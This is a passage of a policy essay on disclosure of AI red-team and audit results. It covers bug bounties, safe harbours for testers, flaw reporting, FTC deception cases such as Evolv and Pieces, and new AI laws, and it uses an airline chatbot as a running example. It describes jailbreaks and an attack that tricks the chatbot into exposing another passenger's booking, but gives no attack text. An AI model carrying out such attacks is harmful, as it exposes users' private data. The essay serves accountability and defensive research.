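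The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 comes closer to covering clean results than security's own norms do. It asks embedded evaluators to be open about their methods, findings and access, and about the terms of the evaluation. These duties don't depend on finding a flaw. But the letter addresses only the leading AI companies, so the airline and its testers could ignore it.

The history of bug bounties also gives a reason for caution in borrowing the practice. In 2016, two hackers copied the data of 57 million Uber riders and drivers and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty, ten times the programme's usual ceiling, and had them sign nondisclosure agreements which falsely stated that they had taken no data. The payment and the agreements made the breach look like evidence of good security, as if outsiders had simply reported a weakness and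 the company had rewarded them. The public learned of the theft a year later, and a jury eventually convicted Uber's former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation.

An AI company could legally pay someone for reporting a damaging jailbreak, bind them to a confidentiality clause, and then advertise how much it spends on bounties. A public count of valid reports, with dates and severity, would make this harder, as would a rule that finders may always confirm that a flaw existed.

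Cryptocurrency provides the other warning. Projects that hold customers' money in automated contracts often hire firms to audit the code, and the firms often publish their full reports, which are much more open than an attestation letter. Yet many projects just put the auditors' logos on their websites, and few investors read the reports.

Several security firms had audited Euler Finance, a lending platform, before an attacker took about $197 million from it in March 2023 (most of which was later returned). The flaw was in code that Euler had added after some of the audits. Omniscia, one of the auditors, pointed out that it had never reviewed that code. Another, Sherlock, had reviewed it and missed the flaw. Investors could not tell from the auditors' logos which firms had reviewed the code.

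In April 2023, insiders were suspected of draining about $1.8 million from the exchange Merlin shortly after the security firm CertiK audited it. CertiK's public report had warned about how much power the operators held, but someone who saw only that Merlin had passed an audit would have missed the warning.

These cases show that publishing a full report isn't enough if the company can still reduce it to a badge. The limits have to appear in the sentence that customers read. The cases don't show that code audits are useless. Measuring the value of audits would require comparing thefts from audited projects with thefts from similar unaudited ones.

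### Proposals to bring the norms to AI

In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and 21 colleagues asked AI companies for a legal safe harbour against lawsuits and a technical one against account suspensions, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. An AI company can stop an unwelcome test by locking the tester out. The researchers reported that companies had suspended people's accounts during good-faith work without warning or a chance to appeal.

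Longpre et al. concluded from informal discussions with colleagues that fear of suspension might lead some researchers to choose harmless attacks over dangerous ones, or to tell only a few close contacts what they had found. They suggested that companies let universities or nonprofits approve researchers' accounts, or at least offer a transparent appeals process. Either would reduce the advantage of people who already know someone at the company.

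More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea. Nearly a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that none of the seven major developers the team had reviewed offered comprehensive protection. That finding may be out of date, since companies often change their terms.

Existing protections for security research also leave a gap. The Justice Department's definition covers someone who investigates a "security flaw or vulnerability", but it is much less clear whether it covers someone who tries to get a chatbot to give biased or dangerous advice. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, told the 2024 workshop that the law should explicitly protect this kind of testing.

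A safe harbour would give customers testers whom the company had neither chosen nor paid. The airline could use one to let anyone open two accounts, book a flight on each, and try to read one booking from the other account. They could then check the airline's claim without accessing anyone else's data.

Cattell and colleagues designed a broader system called coordinated flaw disclosure. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. This includes social bias, which wouldn't normally count as a security vulnerability. For the definition to work, the developer would have to publish the model's purpose and limits in a document called an extended model card. The scope could grow if many people began using the model for something the developer hadn't foreseen. An independent panel would settle disputes, and an automated process would check whether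 others could reproduce a reported flaw.

The model card could discourage inflated claims. If the airline writes that its chatbot "keeps your bookings safe", any leak counts as a flaw, so an airline that wants fewer flaws on its record would have to promise less.

Reporting a flaw is still difficult. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting channels run by developers, government bodies and independent databases, and found that many AI researchers didn't know the channels existed. Forms ranged from 7 questions for OpenAI's bounty to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. Most forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to an open text box, although developers said they also needed the version and how the person had accessed it. Without those details, nobody can tell whether a reported flaw affects the product customers use.

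Their answer is a single form that can send one report to many organisations. It builds on a 2025 proposal by Longpre and others for third-party flaw disclosure and adopts its broad view of what people should be able to report. The form has only six required questions and doesn't store reports centrally. CERT, which coordinates the handling of software flaws, and several developers helped design it. The team tested early versions with security researchers but hasn't yet shown that the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

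### What AI bounties let people publish

The same survey covers the large developers' bounties and reporting programmes. Nine of the 12 channels allow public disclosure, including the vulnerability channels run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Only three, including Anthropic's, allow anonymous reports. These are better terms than most hired testers get. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers themselves publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors.

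A bounty's scope can also exclude the failures that customers care about. Google sorts prompt attacks into four categories and accepts three of them in its vulnerability programme, but sends reports of forbidden content elsewhere. A low number of valid bounty reports, even if accurate, might therefore not help a parent judge whether the product gives dangerous advice to children.

Jailbreak bounties can have stricter disclosure rules. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get GPT-5 to answer a set of biology questions. Participants had to sign a nondisclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. It is reasonable to keep a working biological jailbreak secret, but the same terms would also stop a participant who got the model to answer nine of ten questions from contradicting a company that announced "nobody succeeded".

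### What each norm would have changed

Holistic AI's audit of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers are useful trial cases because they failed readers in different ways, or hardly failed them at all.

| Norm | Claude 3.7 Sonnet audit | Constitutional Classifiers tests |
|---|---|---|
| Publication deadline | No change, since Holistic AI published within days | A set date for announcing the universal jailbreaks that experts found later |
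| Scope statement | A plain list of what nobody tried | Little change, since Anthropic gave the main conditions |
| Public flaw record | Other testers' successful attacks in the same place as the 100% score | Entries for the universal jailbreaks and for the installation mistake |
| Safe harbour | Little change, since nobody seems to have obstructed Holistic AI | Little change for invited participants, more for outsiders who wanted to continue |
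| Retest | A dated result for each later version | The same ten questions put to the version in use |

Readers of the Claude audit would have benefited most from the scope statement. They would have learned from it that the testers never adapted an attack to Claude's replies, and what the 200 prompts outside the jailbreak test were. Fortune could still have run its headline, but its reporter would have had these facts.

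A shared record would have helped for a different reason. Lakera and Promptfoo published much worse results for the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on separate websites and with separate scoring. A buyer who looked up the model in a shared record would have seen that attackers had succeeded. Someone would first have had to decide which results belonged in it, though. Lakera's haiku about chemistry broke the operator's rules but presumably none of Anthropic's, so a panel like the one Cattell and colleagues propose would have to decide whether the developer's or the operator's intent counts.

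The deadline matters for the classifiers because Anthropic itself disclosed the experts' universal jailbreaks for its two-stage filters, and did so in a footnote. Under Project Zero's rules, the experts would have set the date and written the notice.

A retest would have helped explain why the prototype withstood its bounty but the later version was broken in the public demo. The demo couldn't verify the bounty's result by NIST's standard, because Anthropic had changed the filters, the questions and the rules at the same time. An exact repeat would have taken about 3,000 more hours of testing, which few companies would pay for.

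Repeating a test is also less informative for AI than for ordinary software. If a company knows that testers will return with the same 37 jailbreaks, it can train the model to refuse those prompts but not similar ones. In a good retest, testers would repeat the old attacks to check the repairs, then spend some hours trying new ones.

### Flaws that don't fit the software pattern

Software companies can usually write a patch, but Cattell and colleagues point out that an AI developer may have to retrain the model, change its structure or give up one of its uses. Ninety days might not be enough for that, and a fix for one jailbreak may leave many variants working. Models also make mistakes all the time, so a single bad answer often means little. Cattell and colleagues compare this to a spam filter, where a report that one unwanted message got through is nearly useless, but a simple recipe for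 getting any message through deserves attention.

A company can still publish on time. The deadline could apply to a notice disclosing that the flaw exists, how often the attack works and whether a repair is ready. Without a repair, the company can at least withdraw the claim the flaw contradicts. The airline could also remove the chatbot's access to bookings until it has a better fix.

Many faults in AI products can be fixed with ordinary software security. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads threat analysis at CERT, told the Stanford workshop that secure development would have prevented about half of the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems. The airline's leak is probably one of these. The airline can set its booking database to block access to other customers' bookings, even if a user tricks the chatbot into requesting them.

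Another difficulty is that one attack may work on many models. Carlini noted that a flaw in a developer's programming interface also affects every company that builds on it, and that it wasn't clear whom to tell. ISO considers coordination especially important when a flaw affects several vendors. AI companies have a competitive reason to fix their own model quietly and leave their rivals exposed.

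Majumdar and colleagues propose routing reports through disclosure centres. Each report would carry tags, and organisations would subscribe to the tags that concern them. For example, Meta might subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, while a government agency might subscribe to all reports about cyberattacks. People who find flaws would then not have to write to each company separately. But more people would also have details of a working attack before every company had fixed the flaw, so the centres would need to limit who receives the full details.

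Project Zero's experience suggests that buyers need notice too. Willis describes an "upstream patch gap", the period when a supplier has a fix but the companies that use its component haven't yet added it to their products. An airline could have the same problem if its supplier fixed a model but the airline's chatbot kept running on the old version. A public alert would prompt the airline to ask whether its chatbot had the fix.

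The most serious objection is that some details are too dangerous to publish. Project Zero has defended its deadlines by arguing that revealing a few unfixed flaws makes little difference to attackers in the short term, because turning a report into a practical attack is hard work. TechSpot's *Over 95% of the 1,600 vulnerabilities discovered by Google's Project Zero* quotes this argument and reports the high share of flaws that companies had fixed in time. The argument doesn't carry over well to jailbreaks, because a working prompt is itself the attack and copying it takes no skill.

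AI disclosure should therefore borrow the early alert, but not always the later release of details. For a jailbreak about biological weapons, the public notice could give the model, the date, the subject and whether the attack was universal, while the text of the jailbreak stays private indefinitely. Even private sharing sometimes needs care. Possessing sexual images of children, including model-generated ones, can be a crime, so FLARE-AI directs people who find them to the proper authorities instead of accepting the evidence.

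### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

Disclosure is supposed to lead to repairs. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* is the largest count so far of how AI companies respond to such disclosures, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports on leading models, which government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings.

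The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks. Of those, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), the researchers found no publicly documented response from the company that was specific and proportionate.

To count as having responded, a company had to describe a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly credit the finding that prompted it. A developer that fixed a jailbreak without announcing it would count as not having responded. The 86% figure therefore measures how often public evidence of a response was missing, and the share of findings that companies ignored could be much lower. Some companies may also have judged, rightly or wrongly, that a finding needed no change.

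The study also found signs that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

Readers can see on Project Zero's page that Adobe took 42 days to close a report of a flaw in its software, but for most of the significant findings in the Belfer study, they can't tell whether the AI company did anything. This matters because when a developer cites outside testing as a reason to trust its model, readers will assume that it acted on what the testers found.

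The Belfer Center study recommends formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, modelled on oversight in industries such as drugs and transport. A company could adopt the response procedure immediately. For each finding, it would publish the date of the report, the action it took or its reason for taking none, and the result of any retest. The airline's first entry might read: "Two ways to see another passenger's booking were reported on 13 March and fixed on 20 March. Both attacks failed on retest, which did not include a search for new ones."

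## When an overstated safety claim breaks the law

The airline can legally ignore every disclosure norm in computer security, but the law limits what it can advertise. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in US commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. Most companies that run a chatbot come under the FTC, though a real US airline would answer to the Department of Transportation, which enforces a very similar rule.

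### What makes a claim deceptive

In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) says a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what people choose or do.

Under this rule, an inflated claim can be deceptive even if it was a sincere mistake, because none of the three conditions concerns the company's state of mind. What the marketing manager believed may still determine whether the claim is safety-washing or honest overreach. The FTC also doesn't have to show that the claim actually fooled anyone.

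If reasonable people could understand a claim in two ways and one meaning is false, the seller is liable for the false one. That matters for a word like "passed", which some readers will take to mean "has no serious flaws". Accurate text may not make up for a false headline, because many people read only the headline. The FTC treats claims that significantly involve safety as material.

Whether a claim is misleading also depends on its audience. The FTC judges an advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. "Resisted 37 known jailbreaks" might therefore be acceptable in a brochure for security engineers but misleading on a page where families book flights.

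A true statement can deceive if it creates a false belief that one more fact would have prevented. An airline could break the law this way if it advertises that experts spent two weeks attacking its chatbot but doesn't say that they attacked last year's version. But the FTC doesn't regard every omission as deceptive, even when the missing information would help consumers, so the airline doesn't have to list its testers' hours and methods every time it mentions the test.

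The FTC generally doesn't act against "puffing", vague exaggeration that ordinary people don't take seriously. But it rejected this defence for a television antenna advertised as an "electronic miracle", because alongside the seller's other inflated claims, the phrase would have helped persuade people that the antenna was better than its rivals.

### Evidence first, advertisement second

Under a second policy statement (FTC, 1984), anyone who makes an objective claim about a product implies that they have a reasonable basis for it, and they must have that basis before the advertisement appears. If the airline advertises its chatbot's security in March and hires a red team in May, it breaks the rule in March, even if the testers find nothing. The FTC may decide not to pursue a claim that turns out to be true, but advertisers can't undo the violation with entirely new evidence.

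How much evidence a claim needs depends on the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. A company that mentions its evidence, for example by writing "tests prove", sets itself a higher standard because it must have at least the level of support it advertises. Preston's article *Description and Analysis of FTC Order Provisions Resulting From References in Advertising* treats citing proof and citing mere evidence as separate kinds of misrepresentation. By that logic, "tests suggest" commits a company to less than "tests prove".

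Quoting test results selectively is also risky. The FTC's guidance for marketers, *Last Shill and “Test”-ament*, warns them against cherry-picking data unless they make very clear that they are showing the best case. An airline that hires ten red-team firms and quotes the only clean result would be ignoring that advice.

The FTC can also privately ask companies for evidence that passengers can't see, and it can follow up with a formal demand. That demand could produce the nine reports the airline filed away, but someone at the agency would first have to suspect that they exist.

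### Three sentences about one test

Suppose two outside testers attacked the airline's chatbot for 160 hours in March 2026 and couldn't reach anyone else's booking. The airline could make a mild or a strong safety claim from this result.

| What the airline writes | What a passenger may take from it | What the airline needs first |
|---|---|---|
| "We care about your privacy, and experts red-team our chatbot." | Competent people attacked it and left nothing alarming unfixed | Evidence that the tests take place, and no serious open finding |
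| "In March 2026, independent experts attacked our chatbot for 160 hours and could not open another passenger's booking." | The experts had no stake in the result, this is the same chatbot, and no other test went worse | The report, the contract, a record of later changes, and the results of any other tests |
| "Tests prove that our chatbot cannot leak your booking." | Nobody can do it | Tests capable of proving that |

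The first sentence is probably lawful. Its opening words are puffery, and the rest is true if the tests happen. It may also imply that the results were good, but the FTC might need a survey of readers to establish that. Microsoft's statement that DeepSeek R1 had undergone "rigorous red teaming" raises the same difficulty.

The second is a factual claim that the airline can support, provided nothing important has changed since the test. The word most open to challenge is "independent", because a reasonable passenger might want to know if the testing firm also sells the airline its filters.

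The third sentence would probably break the rule even though the test was real and found no leaks. By the rule of three, 160 hours without a leak are compatible with a rate as high as one leak per 53 hours of similar attack, and no time-limited test can prove that a leak is impossible. ElevenLabs' statement that 5,835 tests confirmed its agents' robustness is also a claim about what tests establish. The company would need results that confirm it, which it may well have, because the number of tests alone wouldn't be enough.

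### Evolv and its "fully independent" tester

As of early December 2026, no US regulator or court appears to have decided a case that depended on an AI red-team result. The closest parallel involves Evolv, which sells AI scanners meant to detect weapons as people walk through. According to the FTC, more than 800 American schools used them.

In 2021 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), at the University of Southern Mississippi, tested Evolv's scanner at a stadium in Ohio. NBC Chicago reports that Evolv released a 25-page report, which showed the scanner doing relatively well, and withheld a 52-page one. The longer report became public only after the security research firm IPVM got it through a public records request.

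The public report scored the scanner at 2.84 out of 3, according to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*, but the private one gave it 1.3 out of 3 for large knives, which it had missed in 42% of 24 walkthroughs. An Evolv employee had also used tracked changes to delete the conclusion that "knives were not consistently detected" from a draft. NCS4 told the BBC that it had used tracked changes to collect feedback and hadn't let Evolv edit the report directly. Evolv didn't dispute the private findings but argued that publishing them would give attackers a blueprint. That is a fair reason to withhold which knives get through, but it doesn't justify telling the public, as Evolv's chief executive had, that the system had signatures for "all the large tactical knives".

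Evolv promoted the test as validation by "a trusted, fully independent third party". The FTC sued in November 2024, and *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the charges. One count concerned the scanner's performance, and another concerned how Evolv had advertised the test. The FTC alleged that Evolv hadn't disclosed that it had helped design the test, worked with NCS4 to remove negative information, and sponsored lunches at NCS4's conferences.

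This second count matters most for red teaming, because the FTC treated a company's hidden influence over a test as deceptive in its own right. According to the FTC, Evolv's testing met neither the third premise, that testers are free to report bad results, nor the fourth, that bad results reach the public. All five commissioners, from both parties, voted to bring the case.

The case settled at once, so no court decided whether the allegations were true, and Evolv neither admitted nor denied them. Its interim chief executive told Computing that the inquiry was about "past marketing language", not the system's value. Evolv paid no fine but had to let certain schools cancel their contracts. This excluded schools that had bought 15 or more scanners or tried them for at least 30 days before buying, presumably because they had more chance to judge the scanners themselves.

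The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), also restricts what Evolv may say about "testing, or the results of any testing". For such claims, Evolv needs objective evidence from qualified people, produced by methods that their profession generally accepts as reliable. The evidence must also be sufficient given everything else that is known, so Evolv can't rely on its best report and ignore a worse one.

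The order binds only Evolv, but it gives an idea of what the FTC might demand of an AI company. A red-team firm could struggle to meet a similar demand because red teaming has few generally accepted methods.

A company can also misstate who tested its product. In February 2024, Evolv said that testers including Britain's National Protective Security Authority had found its scanner highly effective. The BBC found that the authority doesn't do that type of testing, according to Silicon UK.

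### Pieces and one error in 100,000

Texas brought a case against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, over the error rate it advertised for its AI software, which summarises patients' records for hospital staff. The company claimed a rate of less than 1 in 100,000. The state's attorney general concluded that such claims "were likely inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals", according to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*. At least four large hospitals had been giving the software patient data.

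By the rule of three, Pieces would need about 300,000 summaries in a row without an error to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000. If a clinician took one minute to check each summary (an optimistic figure chosen for illustration), checking them all would take 5,000 hours.

Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its figure, which it said came from a system that classified errors by severity. It also said the industry had no common system of that kind. This is a reasonable defence of the measurement, but it also shows how the advertisement could mislead, because a hospital that reads "error" in the ordinary sense will assume the figure covers mistakes that the company's definition may leave out.

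WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) describes the September 2024 settlement, which imposed no financial penalty. For five years, unless the state ends the agreement sooner, Pieces must explain what its advertised metrics mean and how it calculated them, and must tell customers about known limits and risks. Instead of explaining its metrics, Pieces can have an independent auditor support its claims. That option protects trade secrets, but customers then have to trust the auditor rather than judge the method themselves.

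The first option would suit red-team results well, because an attack success rate of 2% means little until the company says what counted as a success, which attacks were tried and who carried them out.

### SolarWinds and the safety of vague praise

Misleading statements about security can also break the laws that protect investors. In 2020, hackers widely believed to be from Russian intelligence hid malicious code in a SolarWinds software update, exposing thousands of the company's customers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its security chief in 2023, alleging, among other things, that a "Security Statement" on its website had overstated how well the company protected itself.

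In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds. *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum and Rudawski, 2025) explains that he regarded the company's press releases, blog posts and podcasts as "non-actionable corporate puffery". He let the SEC continue over the Security Statement's specific claims about passwords and access controls, because investors could have relied on them and the SEC had alleged in enough detail that the company's practices were different.

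The SEC never proved that allegation. In 2025 it conceded that SolarWinds had carried out several of the practices in the statement, including rules on password complexity and role-based access. On 20 November 2025 it dropped the case for good. In its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC added that the decision doesn't necessarily reflect its position on any other case. Tannenbaum and Rudawski, lawyers at a firm that advises companies, warn that state regulators and private plaintiffs can still sue over similar statements.

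A precise account of the red-team test creates legal risk for the airline only if it's wrong, and the airline can document each date, version number and finding before it publishes. A cautious lawyer might still advise replacing the account with a statement that security is at the heart of everything the airline does, which would be worse for readers because they couldn't check it. The law is least effective against terms like "red-teamed", which sound factual enough to persuade people but are too vague to be false.

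None of the three companies paid a fine. Lawyers' bills and bad publicity still cost money, and Evolv risked losing some school contracts, but a company that expects nothing worse may decide an inflated claim is worth the risk.

### What the new AI laws require of outside testers

Several newer laws deal with safety claims directly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bans developers of the most capable models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bans the largest of them from making such statements about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

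The ban is narrow. Under the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with weapons such as nerve agents, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. A developer could break this law by falsely saying its model couldn't help anyone make a nerve agent, but an airline couldn't break it by exaggerating the security of its bookings.

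Legislators also weakened the ban before passing it. They exempted statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A developer that honestly overstates a model's safety may therefore avoid liability under California's law, though the FTC's rule can still apply. The largest developers, as the law defines them, have annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

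According to Mayer Brown (2025), these developers must also publish the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and how much outside evaluators were involved. They can do this in the system cards they already publish. For models used only inside the company, they send confidential summaries of their assessments to the state's emergency office.

SB 53 doesn't define how independent an outside evaluator must be. A developer could report that an outside firm took part without disclosing that it had paid the firm, chosen its questions and approved its draft. If the developer called that firm independent, the ban on misleading statements might still apply, but only if the claim was material and concerned catastrophic risk.

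New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' November 2026 article says the act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. The act doesn't require annual independent audits.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Developers will find it much harder to hide an audit that everyone knows is due. How freely the auditors can report will still depend on who selects and pays them.

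The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for "independent external evaluators" when a model could pose systemic risks. However, a company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if the company looked for a qualified evaluator early enough and failed to find one. The second exception is understandable while so few groups can do the work, but it gives companies less reason to help new evaluators get started.

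The European Commission can also run its own evaluations, so the developer doesn't choose the evaluator. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, supports much of the Commission's draft of March 2026, including a power to make a company switch off any logging that would let the company watch the evaluation. But Uuk, who works at the Future of Life Institute, finds the rules on independence too weak. They cover only the previous 12 months, leave out research funding and computing credits, and don't require experts to declare conflicts of interest. By comparison, the EU's medicines agency bars people who worked for drug companies in the past three years.

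Uuk would nevertheless let people move straight from AI companies into evaluation until August 2028, because qualified candidates are so scarce. Uuk also proposes that experts not work for AI companies for a year after evaluating, so that they don't write lenient reports in the hope of a job. The draft had no provision for publishing results, so the public might learn nothing from even a fully independent evaluation.

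### Auditors by 31 December

The White House has set the nearest deadline, 31 December 2026. On 29 September, companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the deadline. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

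Under that timetable, the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what adequate controls look like. Auditors chosen early could help the companies prepare, but an auditor who has helped to design a control will find it awkward to fail that control later. "Outside" means only that the auditor isn't on the company's staff, so Accenture counts as outside Anthropic even though the two have a large business partnership.

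A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. If one of the six companies tells customers that outside auditors have checked its safety, it is making a factual claim, and the ordinary rules on deception apply.

### Would mandatory audits help?

An auditor with enough access can check things that customers can't, such as whether the company tested the system it sells and whether it withheld bad results. Regular audits would also make a single passed red-team test less valuable as advertising, because buyers could ask for the latest audit instead.

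The strongest evidence for caution comes from Gujarat, where the law already required pollution audits. Clean reports there meant very little until Duflo and colleagues changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked. Clean reports in Illinois could also mean very little if developers can choose a lenient firm.

Brundage and colleagues warn that frontier AI auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise". They propose standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping around for auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with standards approved by the government, that could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the board that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. Such a body could also check that auditors carry out the repeat reviews they promise,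 which the FTC said TRUSTe often failed to do. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could gain from a larger market for audits, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate, though they are also asking for oversight of their own work.

Even a sound certificate wouldn't protect a company that overstates what it covers. Since 1984, the FTC's policy has been that approval from an industry's self-regulatory body doesn't automatically protect an advertiser. If an auditor examined only a developer's written procedures, and the developer advertised its model as "independently audited for safety", the FTC could ask, as it did about Evolv, what the outsiders tested, what they found, and how much the company was involved in the report.
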